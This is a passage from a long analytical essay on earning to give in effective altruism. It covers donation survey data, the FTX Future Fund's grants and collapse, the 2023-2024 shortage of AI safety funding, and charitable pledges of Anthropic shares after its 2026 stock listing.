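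In 2019, the top 1.3 per cent were at most 27 people. Six respondents who earned $1 million or more gave 35 per cent of all the money donated. People earning to give were about 15 per cent of the sample and gave nearly half the money. If all six of the highest earners were earning to give, the rest of that group gave at most 15 per cent of the total, which is no more than their share of the respondents.

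80,000 Hours had found the same pattern on a smaller scale. It randomly sampled ten of the 39 people it knew of who had turned to earning to give partly because of its advice. The ten had donated about £255,000 in total over three years, and £197,000 of that came from one employee of a trading firm. Half of them had given less than £1,500 each.

The 2019 figures imply that people earning to give donated an average of about $25,000, compared with $11,000 for staff of effective altruism non-profits, who were 8 per cent of the sample and gave 12 per cent of the money. The difference, $14,000 a year, is a rough estimate of how much more people donate by earning to give. In 2018, the median leader valued a junior hire at more than ten times that amount, $150,000 a year.

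The averages do not show how much any one person would have given in a different career. Rethink Priorities pointed out that this is unknown for the non-profit staff, and that people who choose such work may be unusually generous. The leaders' answers were also probably too high. Still, the gap is large enough to matter to a programmer who assumes that a well-paid job is enough to justify earning to give. Her case depends on earning and donating far more than most people counted as earning to give.

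### Who the surveys missed

Nobody has a list of effective altruists from which to draw a random sample. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* adds that many people do not respond to the survey and that response rates probably differ between groups. Earlier estimates suggested that even among very engaged effective altruists, only about 40 per cent completed it, and among Giving What We Can members, only 20 per cent.

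In 2014 Hurford and colleagues tried to check their survey sample by messaging 200 randomly chosen members of the movement's Facebook group and offering them a chance to win $250. Only 28 replied. They did not differ significantly from the Facebook users already in the survey, but with so few replies even a 20-point difference would not have been clear.

People who skip the survey or don't report their donations could skew the donation figures in either direction. People with demanding, well-paid jobs may have less time for surveys, which would leave out some of the largest donors. People who give little may prefer not to report it, which would push the figures up. Rethink Priorities' rough central estimate was that non-billionaire effective altruists gave $43.6 million a year in total, about four times what respondents reported for 2019.

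For anyone worried about fading commitment, the most serious gap in the survey data is the people who drifted away. In the 2020 survey, respondents who could be matched to their answers from a year earlier had given slightly more than they planned, by about $60 at the median. When Rethink Priorities compared all of one year's plans with all of the next year's gifts, gifts fell short by about $450 at the median and more than $2,000 on average. One likely reason for the difference is that people who kept to their plans were more willing to take the survey again, although changes in who took the survey could also explain it.

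Among respondents who said they had taken the Giving What We Can pledge and reported incomes above $5,000, fewer than half had given a tenth of their income in the previous year. Some had pledged only recently, so this figure understates how many kept the pledge.

### Following advice or following money

80,000 Hours began steering people towards direct work in the second half of 2015, and .impact released that year's survey in November. The 2015 figure of 36 per cent is therefore a rough baseline. If many people followed the advice, the share should have fallen over the next few years as students chose careers and older members changed jobs.

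The share of effective altruists earning to give probably fell, but the evidence for when is poor. The best evidence is the decline among non-students between 2017 and 2020, which Rethink Priorities thought was real despite the change in wording. The 2022 figure of 10 per cent is lower still, but it comes from a different question. Even a clear decline would not show that people were responding to advice. Large donors were contributing more money over the same years, so people who had never read a career guide could have decided that their own donations mattered less.

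The two explanations, advice from 2015 and current funding, lead to different predictions only when money becomes scarce again, as it did between 2022 and 2024. Over that period, the share earning to give rose from 10.2 to 15 per cent on the same question, which fits a response to funding better than a delayed response to the 2015 advice. If both samples were random, the increase is too large to be sampling error, because the 95 per cent margin on the difference is about 2 points.

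The increase in earning to give does not come mainly from undecided people choosing a strategy, either. The share still deciding fell from 19.6 to 14 per cent. If those people had spread across the other strategies in proportion, earning to give would have gained less than 1 percentage point.

But the number of respondents earning to give did not rise. The percentages correspond to at least 330 people in 2022 and at most about 310 in 2024, when the survey had over a third fewer respondents. The share rose because far fewer people with other strategies took part. Respondents were also older, and fewer were students, so more of them had salaries to give from. The survey stopped asking about donations after 2020, so donation figures can't be used to check whether earning to give grew.

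The 2022 and 2024 surveys also reached mostly different people. Of the 2022 respondents who had left an email address or logged in, about three-quarters could not be found in the 2024 data. Some had left the movement, while others had skipped the survey or used a different address. Rethink Priorities has used the remaining quarter to trace how individuals' political views changed. Comparing their careers in the same way would show whether people moved from direct work to earning to give when money became scarce, or whether those already earning to give were more likely to keep answering.

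## The FTX boom and collapse, 2021 to 2022

In July 2021, Benjamin Todd estimated in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, up from about $10 billion in 2015. More than a third of that money belonged to the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt sixteen months later.

### Todd's count of money and people

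Todd counted wealth that its owners planned to give away, most of which was still in shares.

| Source | Billions of dollars committed |
|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 22.5 |
| FTX team | 16.5 |
| GiveWell's other donors | 3.3 |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 |
| Founders Pledge, Giving What We Can and other medium-sized donors | 1.8 |
| Total | 46.1 |

He warned that the total could easily be off by $10 billion and that he had made most of the estimates off the top of his head. The estimates also cover all causes, although he thought funding for work on the long-term future, which includes AI risk, had grown faster than funding for global health.

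He estimated that committed funds had grown by about 37 per cent a year since 2015. The movement had about 7,400 active members, a number that had grown by only 10 to 20 per cent a year from 2018 to 2020. Donors were giving away about $420 million a year, roughly 1 per cent of what they had committed.

Todd used some partly invented numbers to show what this meant for hiring. He assumed that donors employ 30 per cent of the movement's members at $100,000 a year each, and can spend 2 per cent of their capital a year without running it down. With 2,500 members and $10 billion in 2015, salaries would have cost $75 million a year and donors could have spent $200 million, leaving $125 million unused. With 7,500 members and $50 billion in 2021, salaries would have cost $225 million and donors could have spent $1 billion, leaving $775 million. He called this surplus a funding overhang.

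FTX accounts for nearly all of the change in the ratio of money to people between 2015 and 2021. Excluding FTX, committed funds in 2021 were $29.6 billion, about three times the 2015 figure, and in Todd's illustration the number of people had also tripled. Money per person was therefore about $4 million in both years, or about $6 million in 2021 with FTX included. Even without FTX, the yearly surplus would have grown to about $370 million.

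Todd warned that FTX's value could easily fall by 80 per cent in a market crash, and that the price would probably collapse if the founders tried to sell a large part of their shares. He advised other donors with savings to avoid investments that rose and fell with FTX or Facebook.

Todd's career advice nevertheless assumed that the surplus would last for years. He would usually have chosen one more person able to devise, lead or assess large projects over a donor giving $3 million a year, and often over one giving $10 million. He valued supporting staff, such as research assistants and operations specialists, at $400,000 to $4 million a year. In 2018, the median leader had valued a junior hire at about $150,000 a year. Todd's figures were his own judgement, and he said they depended hugely on fit, but hardly any programmer could have donated even $400,000 a year.

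Jobs were still scarce. Todd counted about 40 supporting vacancies in two months, which implies about 240 a year. He guessed that about 1,000 members were early in their careers and looking for such jobs.

He called FTX's success "arguably a huge vindication of the idea of earning to give", but thought so much new money made further donations less valuable. He encouraged people already earning to give to consider switching, especially if they had no chance of an extreme payoff, such as from selling a start-up.

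### Bankman-Fried and the Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when MacAskill gave a talk there on earning to give in 2012. He worked for the trading firm Jane Street, then moved into cryptocurrency and founded FTX in 2019 with the stated goal of earning to give. Forbes put his wealth at about $9 billion in April 2021 and $16.2 billion that July. By May 2022 the estimate was $24 billion, and he intended to give away almost all of it. 80,000 Hours featured him on its website as a positive example.

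In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to support projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including work on the safe development of AI. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle give up to $1 billion. It especially sought projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

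One leader had complained in 2018 that Nick Beckstead had too little time. Beckstead later helped run the FTX Future Fund. Because the Fund had so much money to give and so few staff, it tried offering independent part-time grantmakers budgets to make grants from, starting with 21 people and expanding to more than 100. Staff screened their choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours.

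Beckstead and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, reported the first four months of grants and investments:

| How the Fund found the project | Grants | Total | AI grants | Total for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time grantmakers | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call for applications | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Fund staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | about $5 million |
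| All | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

AI received 29 per cent of the grants but 15 per cent of the money, because its average grant was about $260,000, compared with $600,000 for everything else. FTX's investment in the AI company Anthropic was separate from these grants.

Many of the AI grants paid people to enter the field, so someone without an offer from an established organisation could now be paid to find out whether they were good at the work. The part-time grantmakers made more than 30 grants for training or changing careers, from $1,450 to $175,000, and more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to spend a summer on research or study, mostly in AI safety. Another grant, of up to $490,000, paid for as many as 100 students to study machine learning and AI safety for nine weeks, or about $4,900 each.

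The Fund's favourite example came from biosecurity. A part-time grantmaker read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund him to work on the subject full time. The student had a law firm job offer that would soon expire. The Fund approved $175,000 within 24 hours, and he turned the firm down.

The open call was less successful. The Fund received over 1,700 applications and accepted 4 per cent. First reviewers thought a fifth of the applications deserved a fairly close look, but the Fund rejected more than four-fifths of those. Beckstead and colleagues had hoped that technology entrepreneurs outside the movement would start new organisations, but few did. This fits Todd's view that founders were scarcer than money. However, the call was open for only three weeks, which gave people with full-time jobs very little time to plan an organisation.

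### Ambition and MacAskill's warnings

Career advice at the time encouraged people to plan for large sums. *The growth of effective altruism* (Todd, October 2021) argued that the movement should be more ambitious, and 80,000 Hours listed founding a new project among its priority paths. *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (MacAskill, May 2022) made the fullest case for this, along with warnings. MacAskill was on the Future Fund's team, so he was helping to spend the money he was writing about.

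He recalled that in 2013 about a dozen people had worked in a poorly lit basement under an Oxford estate agent, on starting salaries of £15,000 a year. He had once lent the organisation his life savings of £7,000 so that it could pay its staff. He thought this frugality had made sense then, but that saving staff time now mattered more than saving money.

MacAskill also argued for trying things out instead of studying them at length. In his example, a funder makes 100 grants of $100,000 each, and 99 achieve nothing. The other reveals a way to spend $100 million that does 20 per cent more good per dollar than the funder's next-best use of the money. The funder has spent $10 million to gain the equivalent of $20 million. This gain depends on the funder still having the $100 million when the successful project is ready to grow.

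His warnings were mostly about how the money would affect the people receiving it:

- Visible luxury could put off morally serious people, who might reasonably doubt the motives of someone flying business class.
- People might come to believe whatever helped them get funding.
- Applicants encouraged to make big plans might resent being turned down.
- Mediocre projects could limp on when their staff would do more good elsewhere.

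He recommended more independent funders, a willingness to close weak projects, and talking to others before starting something that might do harm. He also said the movement's funding could fall a lot within five years, "especially if FTX crashes". But on balance he thought the movement was more likely to fail by being too timid than by doing damage, and he did not think FTX's success was a huge fluke.

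These warnings cover how donors spend money but not how they make it. MacAskill wrote that the worst outcome for a company is generally bankruptcy, while a project meant to do good can cause almost unlimited harm. But FTX was a company, and its bankruptcy harmed many people besides its owners.

### November 2022 from the grantee's side

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing. The Future Fund's team had resigned the day before. They wrote in an open letter that they were "devastated" that the Fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had committed to (Fortune, 2022). A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

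People whose grants had not yet arrived lost their income. Some grants were meant to let people leave other work, so a grantee could have turned down or resigned from a secure job because the Fund had promised money it could no longer pay.

Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it. American bankruptcy law lets the estate, which collects the company's assets for its creditors, reclaim some payments made before the failure. Payments from the last 90 days, in this case since about mid-August, are especially open to recovery, and the estate can sometimes recover gifts made much earlier. Many grantees had to return money.

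Suppose a programmer received $90,000 in September to spend a year retraining in AI safety, and had spent $20,000 on rent and food by mid-November. She could not safely spend the remaining $70,000, and she might also have to repay the $20,000 she had spent. Even if the law let her keep everything, she might think the money belonged to FTX's customers.

Being paid to start had made it easier to try AI safety work, but a newcomer whose only funder was FTX depended on a cryptocurrency company's survival for their income. A person living on an individual grant bears all of this risk, whereas an established employer would have absorbed some of it, because it could lose one grant and still pay salaries.

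### What a donation was worth afterwards

Without FTX's $16.5 billion, Todd's total falls by 36 per cent, and so does money per person. In the Cobb–Douglas model, the dollar value of an extra worker falls by the same proportion, so a donation-equivalent of $120,000 before the collapse would become about $77,000. The hypothetical programmer who could donate an extra $78,000 a year should have chosen direct work before the collapse and, narrowly, earning to give after it.

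Her real position would have been less clear, because nobody had begun to spend most of the lost money. By MacAskill's figures, assuming a 5 per cent return, Bankman-Fried and his co-founder Gary Wang would have had to give away about $1.5 billion a year just to stop their fortunes growing. The Future Fund had given $132 million in its first four months. The loss was enormous relative to what people had planned, but smaller relative to what organisations were already spending.

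A better reason to think that donations had become more valuable is that many projects had lost a funder who had already agreed to pay for them. A small donor in 2015 could reasonably worry that Open Philanthropy had funded all the good AI safety proposals, but by December 2022 she could look for projects that the Future Fund had approved but not paid. The Fund had made some of its decisions quickly, so its approval was only modest evidence that a project was good, but it gave her a place to start.

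The effect on career advice was gradual. By May 2023, 80,000 Hours (2023) had moved founding a new project from its priority paths to a list of high-impact but especially competitive options. Its reasons included the loss of funding and the number of recently started projects. Other funders also had difficulties in 2023, so FTX's collapse was not the only cause of the funding shortage that followed.

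After the collapse, anyone who had changed jobs because money seemed plentiful had to reconsider that reason. Kaufman had left Google only five months earlier, but he had other reasons for moving too. Someone who had resigned only because money seemed plentiful relative to people now had a weaker case for having left.

### What 80,000 Hours changed about conduct

The fraud raised questions about earning to give that were separate from the loss of funding. 80,000 Hours stopped presenting Bankman-Fried as a model, and by the end of November it had removed its links to the Future Fund, according to its *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022). It left up some older discussions of him for transparency, including Todd's 2021 estimate.

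In 2023 it put Bankman-Fried back into its article on earning to give, this time as a warning against taking a harmful job in order to donate. The article says that people who think they are an exception are almost certainly wrong.

The rule would not have kept many people away from FTX. Running an exchange is not an obviously harmful career, and an engineer who joined in 2020 could honestly have believed her work was neutral or better. The harm came from what the company's leaders did with customers' money, which most employees would have struggled to see. 80,000 Hours made other changes that fit the case better. It told readers to limit possible losses, to themselves and the world, before seeking gains, and not to do things that seem very wrong by ordinary standards for a greater good. It also emphasized holding influential people to account more than before, and began to more carefully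 check the people it featured.

The Week's *What crypto’s collapse means for effective altruism and long-termism* quotes Michael Hiltzik of the *Los Angeles Times*, who thought the affair showed "nothing good" about effective altruism in principle or practice and called the movement's relationship with FTX "symbiotic". That description is fair, since the movement got money and Bankman-Fried got a reputation for generosity. It is harder to say whether the movement's principles helped cause the fraud, because nobody can observe his motives directly. 80,000 Hours thought it plausible that his willingness to naively maximise one goal had contributed, and it toned down its own language about doing the "most" good.

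### Seeking extreme wealth in order to give

The case for trying to become extremely rich depends on how unequal donations are. 80,000 Hours says that some careers may let a person give hundreds of times more than others. A 1 per cent chance of donating $500 million is worth $5 million on average, which is more than most salaried donors will give in their lives.

MacAskill applied the same reasoning to recruitment. A retreat that costs $200 per person pays for itself in expected donations if each guest has more than a one in 500,000 chance of being inspired to earn and give away $100 million. He thought the chance was far higher, given FTX and other successes. He also calculated that if Bankman-Fried gave away his whole fortune and the other 7,000 or so members of Giving What We Can gave nothing, the average pledge would still have been worth $2 million, though the same assumptions gave a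 figure close to zero after FTX collapsed in November 2022.

The retreat calculation also leaves out harm. If each guest has a one in 500,000 chance of becoming someone who causes $1 billion in losses, the expected loss is $2,000, ten times the price of the retreat. Nobody knows the probability of either a fortune or a disaster, but a calculation that includes very unlikely fortunes must also include very unlikely disasters.

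A donor might also expect diminishing returns to make big gambles unattractive. They do, but only slightly when other people supply most of the money. Suppose that the good a movement does rises with the square root of its funds, and that the FTX team could stake its $16.5 billion on a fair coin, to double it or lose it all. With the other $29.6 billion safe, the average result of the gamble is:

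(√62.6 + √29.6) / 2 = 6.68

Keeping the money gives √46.1, or 6.79. The gamble reduces the good the movement can expect to do by less than 2 per cent, and slightly better odds would make it worth taking. A donor staking only his own fortune can therefore justify a lot of risk, but the argument fails when other people bear the losses, as they did at FTX.

Great wealth also makes such losses more likely, since its owner has more to protect and fewer people can stop him. 80,000 Hours now says it is "unsure" how much to recommend this kind of earning to give. It advises people who try it to choose advisers willing to challenge them, set up proper corporate governance, and plan how to hand over some decisions about the money. It points out that politicians and heads of large organisations face similar temptations, and that telling every altruistic person to avoid power might not leave the world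 better off. That is a reason not to forbid the path, but founders need to put the safeguards in place before they make their fortunes, because a founder with billions to defend can refuse them.

### Does one fraud count against ordinary earning to give?

80,000 Hours replies that these worries are not a big deal for people earning to give in regular jobs such as accounting, engineering or medicine. This is right for most such people. A salaried programmer has no fortune to defend and can rarely gamble with other people's savings. If she donates every year, the charities already have her money if her employer later fails. Kaufman and Wise gave away about $2 million this way. Hundreds of people had said in surveys that they were earning to give, and one founder's crimes are very weak evidence of how the rest behave.

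The reply is a weaker defence of earning to give in the form the movement had come to promote. Moskovitz, Tuna and the FTX team held 85 per cent of the money in Todd's table, while Giving What We Can's members and the other medium-sized donors held about 2 per cent. In 2022 MacAskill knew of at least one person earning to give outside FTX who was worth over a billion dollars. Bankman-Fried and Wang, who both made their fortunes running FTX, bring the count to three. That is too few people to estimate a rate of fraud from, or to show that the path is safe.

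There is no firm line between an ordinary donor and an ambitious one. Bankman-Fried started out as an employee of a trading firm, a very standard way to earn to give. Todd's 2021 advice gave people in jobs like that a reason to leave unless they had some chance of an extreme payoff. FTX holds few lessons about conduct for a trader who stays in her job and gives away a third of her pay, but most of what 80,000 Hours wrote in 2023 applies to her if she leaves to found a company because her donations seem too small to matter.

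## The funding shortage of 2023 and 2024

AI safety groups struggled to raise money in 2023 and 2024, although the field's main funders were giving about twice as much a year as effective altruists had spent on AI safety in 2019. FTX had collapsed just as it was becoming one of the largest funders. More people were applying for grants, and the remaining funders had become more selective.

### Who gave how much

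The yearly totals come from Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a forum post from July 2023 that he updated in January 2025. McAleese added up the grants for reducing risks from advanced AI that were listed in the large funders' databases. He left out work on nearer-term problems such as fairness, privacy and disinformation.

| Funder | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
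| Open Philanthropy | $46 million | $63.6 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | $13.2 million |
| US National Science Foundation | $10 million | $10 million |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | – | $9.9 million |
| Future of Life Institute | – | $5 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.3 million | $4 million |
| AI Safety Fund (several AI companies) | – | $3 million |
| Manifund (a crowdfunding site) and others | – | $2.5 million |
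| Total | – | $111.2 million |

A dash means that McAleese gave no comparable figure for that year. Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave about $80 million in each year, because Open Philanthropy's increase only offset the fall in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. Open Philanthropy gave 57 per cent of the total in 2024.

McAleese counts a grant in full in the year the funder makes it, so his totals for single years can be misleading. His 2021 total, for example, includes all of an $11 million grant to one Berkeley centre that was meant to last five years. He estimates that the FTX Future Fund gave AI safety about $32 million between February and August 2022, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in all of 2023. He leaves out the Future Fund's later grants because many recipients had to return the money.

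The table's biggest omission is what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. McAleese estimated this at $32 million a year for four companies (range $19 million to $54 million) by multiplying guesses at team size by typical salaries, then doubling the result to cover other costs. The totals also leave out most academic research, most individual donations, and the £100 million that the British government announced for its AI taskforce in April 2023, which alone is more than the 2024 total. The table is therefore a fair guide to what a small non-profit or an independent researcher could apply for, but not to everything society spent on the problem.

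### Open Philanthropy's higher bar

In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to longtermist work (work on humanity's long-term future), a category that included its AI grants. FTX's money was gone, shares in Facebook's parent company had fallen, and more people were seeking grants. Holden Karnofsky announced the end of the pause in January 2023, in *We're no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, and explained how Open Philanthropy had decided what to fund.

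Staff first ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some of FTX's. They next calculated how much they could spend each year if the money was to last 20 to 50 years. With a 5 per cent return after inflation, spending 8 per cent of the original sum each year would use it up in about 20 years, and spending 5.5 per cent in about 50. They then chose a cut-off in the ranking that kept spending sustainable and left some room for growth.

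About 40 per cent of the money Open Philanthropy had given in those 18 months would have cleared the new bar outright. Another 30 per cent would have qualified under certain conditions, such as the grant taking little time to assess. Karnofsky's single best estimate was that 55 per cent would have qualified. He stressed that the grants that fell short had not been bad ones. He also expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, because so many more good projects now lacked a funder.

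In principle, people earning to give could now fund projects that Open Philanthropy had thought worthwhile a year earlier. But Karnofsky did not publish the ranking. Several organisations offered in the comments to let him publish their ratings, while another commenter worried that readers would take a low rating for one grant as a verdict on the whole organisation. Without the ranking, small donors had to find the projects themselves or give to someone who could.

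### The Long-Term Future Fund's appeal

Many of them gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new groups. Its median AI safety grant was $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. In the year to March 2023, it received 878 applications and funded 263, granting about $9.1 million in total.

On 29 August 2023, Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, who helped run the Fund, published an appeal titled *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*. They wanted $6.2 million for the next six months, enough to give out $1 million a month and cover some running costs. They expected about $700,000 in donations. Open Philanthropy had offered to add $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million, which would turn the $700,000 into $2.1 million. That left a gap of $4.1 million, which another $2 million from donors and the rest of the match would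 close.

Open Philanthropy's offer replaced its fixed grants, which had supplied about 40 per cent of the Fund's money in 2022. The Fund wanted more independence, and Open Philanthropy wanted to reduce the risk to its reputation. The two organisations therefore caused part of the shortage, although falling technology share and cryptocurrency prices probably reduced donations too.

The Fund's managers score applications from −5 to +5. They raised the average score needed for a grant from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022, and to 2.9 in the summer of 2023. Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher who reviewed applications for the Fund, said he wanted to fund between a third and a half of the AI safety projects he assessed. At its current level of funding, the Fund would support far fewer.

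Oliver Habryka, another manager, thought the next $1.3 million, including matching money, would pay for some of the best grants he had seen in his time at the Fund. Many of the strongest applications came from people who had just finished SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, and who needed money to continue their research. The Fund had earlier given the programme $316,000, and training these newcomers had created a further need for money to keep them working.

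The managers were asking for donations, so they had reason to describe the need as urgent. But Habryka also said he was unsure how valuable donations beyond about $2 million would be, and Zhang promptly reported when the need eased. By 13 September the Fund had raised $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match, which let it spend about $550,000 a month. Zhang wrote that the Fund was no longer very short of money for the next six months, though it could still use more.

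The remaining gap of $450,000 a month was about an eighth of what Open Philanthropy was spending on AI safety. It was a small part of the field's budget but mattered a great deal to people applying for small grants. Donors had used up the match by 21 December, according to EA Funds, which runs the Fund.

### What $50,000 would have paid for

Zhang and Parikh also published a list of illustrative grants in August 2023, showing what the Fund would support at different levels of income. The grants were fictional composites of real applications. One would have paid a technology policy consultant $50,000 to spend six months advising an American think tank on a new division for existential risk.

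A donor who gave $50,000 would probably not have been the reason this consultant got the grant. The Fund could afford it with an income of $1 million over six months, roughly what it already had in reserves and firm promises. By mid-September it could also afford about half of the additional grants it would make with $5 million. An extra donation would have helped to pay for the other half. The examples at that level were:

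- nine months' support for a gifted machine learning graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000)
- two weeks' work by a legal expert on how antitrust law affects cooperation on AI safety ($2,500)
- a Spanish translation of a series of essays about AI and the future ($15,000)
- places for 10 to 20 materials engineers at a conference on biological risks ($15,000)
- a cybersecurity graduate's time to learn about AI safety and do research ($50 an hour)

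With the match, $50,000 became $150,000, enough to cover the first four grants and 850 hours of the cybersecurity graduate's time. However, donors later used up the match anyway, so her gift probably drew no extra money from Open Philanthropy. In that case, the Fund gained only her $50,000, enough for six of the machine learning graduate's nine months.

Some applicants near the cut-off were less promising. Zhang described a common type as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who had above-average but not exceptional ability and proposed research that the managers did not find compelling. The appeal also acknowledged that small grants might encourage talented people to live from grant to grant when they could do more good in a job in technology, policy or academia.

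Giving $50,000 a year would take a fifth of a $250,000 salary or half of a $100,000 one. The hypothetical programmer's $78,000 a year in extra donations would more than cover it. Most people who said in the 2020 survey that they were earning to give had given far less. Two donors giving $50,000 a year each could fund one new researcher at the machine learning graduate's rate of $100,000 a year.

By the comparison rule, the shortage made earning to give more attractive. Suppose the best unfunded project did 20 per cent more good per dollar than before the shortage (an invented figure), while the programmer's own work stayed just as useful. Her donation-equivalent would fall from $70,000 to about $58,000, and the advantage of earning to give would grow from $8,000 to about $20,000. The same change would not alter the answer for someone with a donation-equivalent of $500,000.

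### Money that the largest funder did not spend

In June 2024 Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, announced it would stop funding some areas, which made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants and less than 10 per cent of any one field. On McAleese's figure for 2024, the cut to AI safety work would be at most about $6 million. Good Ventures said it still planned to increase its giving overall, but that working in so many areas had taken too much of its leaders' time and energy.

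Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, gave the example of research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern, which his staff had wanted to explore. He wrote in *An update from Good Ventures* that depending so heavily on one funder was a structural risk. He said Open Philanthropy would now be more selective about grants that took up Good Ventures' limited attention, and he expected other donors to find better opportunities as a result.

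Dustin Moskovitz explained the decision further in the comments on Berger's post. He felt responsible for what his money supported, and said that energy, attention and political influence ran out sooner than capital. Habryka objected that the policy was more a blacklist than a choice of priorities. His organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs LessWrong and works on AI safety, but he understood that Open Philanthropy could no longer give it Good Ventures' money. Moskovitz replied that he could not know every grantee and had needed to make broad cuts.

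Good Ventures partly reversed the decision in October 2025, when it became willing to consider work on digital minds again and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. Until then, a donor who trusted one of the excluded groups could fund it when Good Ventures would not, which made her money valuable there even if the field as a whole was not especially short of funds.

Open Philanthropy had also been slow to spend in the areas it still supported. Berger reported in March 2024 that its yearly giving across all causes had nearly doubled in two years to more than $750 million. By McAleese's count, only about 6 per cent of that would have gone to AI safety in 2023. A year later, Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, and that this rate of spending was too slow.

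Berger said Open Philanthropy had not given out more money because it struggled to hire qualified senior staff and was disappointed with the results of earlier grants, not because it lacked funds. This is strong evidence against the claim that the whole field was funding-constrained, because Berger was admitting his own organisation's mistake. But it was little help to someone whose application the Long-Term Future Fund had just rejected, since she could not use money that Open Philanthropy had not given out.

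### Whether the advice moved back

80,000 Hours republished its article on earning to give in November 2023, and a post on the EA Forum recommended the article as an introduction, with links to reviews of promising careers such as software engineering and joining a start-up early. But 80,000 Hours did not return to its 2013 advice. It still ranked technical AI safety research and AI policy among its top career paths, and it treated earning to give as a good option mainly for people who were not suited to direct work.

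80,000 Hours argued that money arrives faster than trained researchers. McAleese weighed this against the reply that more money would pay for more training. He noted that SERI MATS accepted only about 60 of the 460 applicants for its summer 2023 programme, although the programme cost less than $1 million. He concluded that experienced mentors and leaders were scarcest, and that more money, researchers and leaders would each help.

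His advice was close to that of 80,000 Hours. He described jobs, independent research and academic study as the main ways to work on AI safety, and suggested that people who did not want to do such work, or who thought changing careers was too risky, earn to give instead. This advice seems right for a reader with a strong offer from a safety organisation. It is less convincing for the many newcomers who would have needed a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to live on, since they would have been competing for scarce funding.

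A software developer who read the list of illustrative grants commented that funding him now seemed a bad idea, and that perhaps he should earn to give so the Fund could support more projects like those on the list.

Another commenter on the republished article said it did not seem to mention combining direct work with earning to give. According to the commenter, some direct jobs, especially in AI safety, paid enough that people could easily donate tens of thousands of dollars a year, and many did. McAleese's estimates support this for AI companies, with median salaries of $290,000 at OpenAI and $360,000 at Anthropic. A tenth of the Anthropic salary is $36,000, slightly more than the Fund's average grant.

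If the hypothetical programmer took a safety job at $360,000 and gave away 30 per cent of her pay, she would donate $108,000, which is $18,000 more than she planned to give from her software salary. Earning to give would then have no financial advantage. But such jobs were rare. By McAleese's estimates, the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture, a smaller London company, had between 25 and 95 people in total.

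## Wealth from AI company shares, 2025 to 2026

By McAleese's count, funders gave about $111 million to AI safety in 2024. When the AI company Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, its founders, staff and the company itself had promised or set aside shares worth about $250 billion for the public good. One per cent of that would be more than 20 times the 2024 total. Little of the $250 billion had reached working charities by early December, and most of it may go to causes other than AI safety.

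### From staff sales to the stock market

Seven people, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. The company pays its staff partly in shares, which were hard to sell while it was private. In 2025, Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20 per cent of the shares of anyone who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The price valued the company at $61.5 billion.

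A larger sale followed in February 2026, soon after investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Current and former employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares, but Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that buyers were struggling to find sellers. Those who kept their shares benefited when the listing valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, four times the February valuation and 24 times the 2025 one, although each share rose by less because the company had issued new ones.

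Anthropic set its IPO price at $83 a share on 18 November. Trading opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. Dina (2026) reported the drop below the IPO price on 24 November in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, and a day later the shares fell to $73.85. They closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026), and traded at about $112 on 1 December.

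CNA's *Anthropic shakes off post-IPO slump to surpass debut opening price* attributes the fall mainly to general doubts about AI investment and a brief leadership crisis at the chip company Nvidia. Dario and Daniela Amodei added to the pressure the day after the debut, when each sold more than $280 million of shares, between 1 and 2 per cent of what each owned.

### Four separate sums

The $250 billion consists of four sums, which differ in who controls the shares and how firm the commitment is. TechCrunch's estimate of $156 billion combines three of these sums and leaves out the largest, the founders' pledges. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) examines that estimate for Fortune. The table values each sum at the lowest share price so far, the offer price and the price on 1 December.

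| Sum | Shares | At $73.85 | At $83 | At $112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 1,361 million | $101 billion | $113 billion | $152 billion |
| Staff pledges | about 242 million | $18 billion | $20 billion | $27 billion |
| Company's matching shares | about 558 million | $41 billion | $46 billion | $62 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $63 billion | $70 billion | $95 billion |

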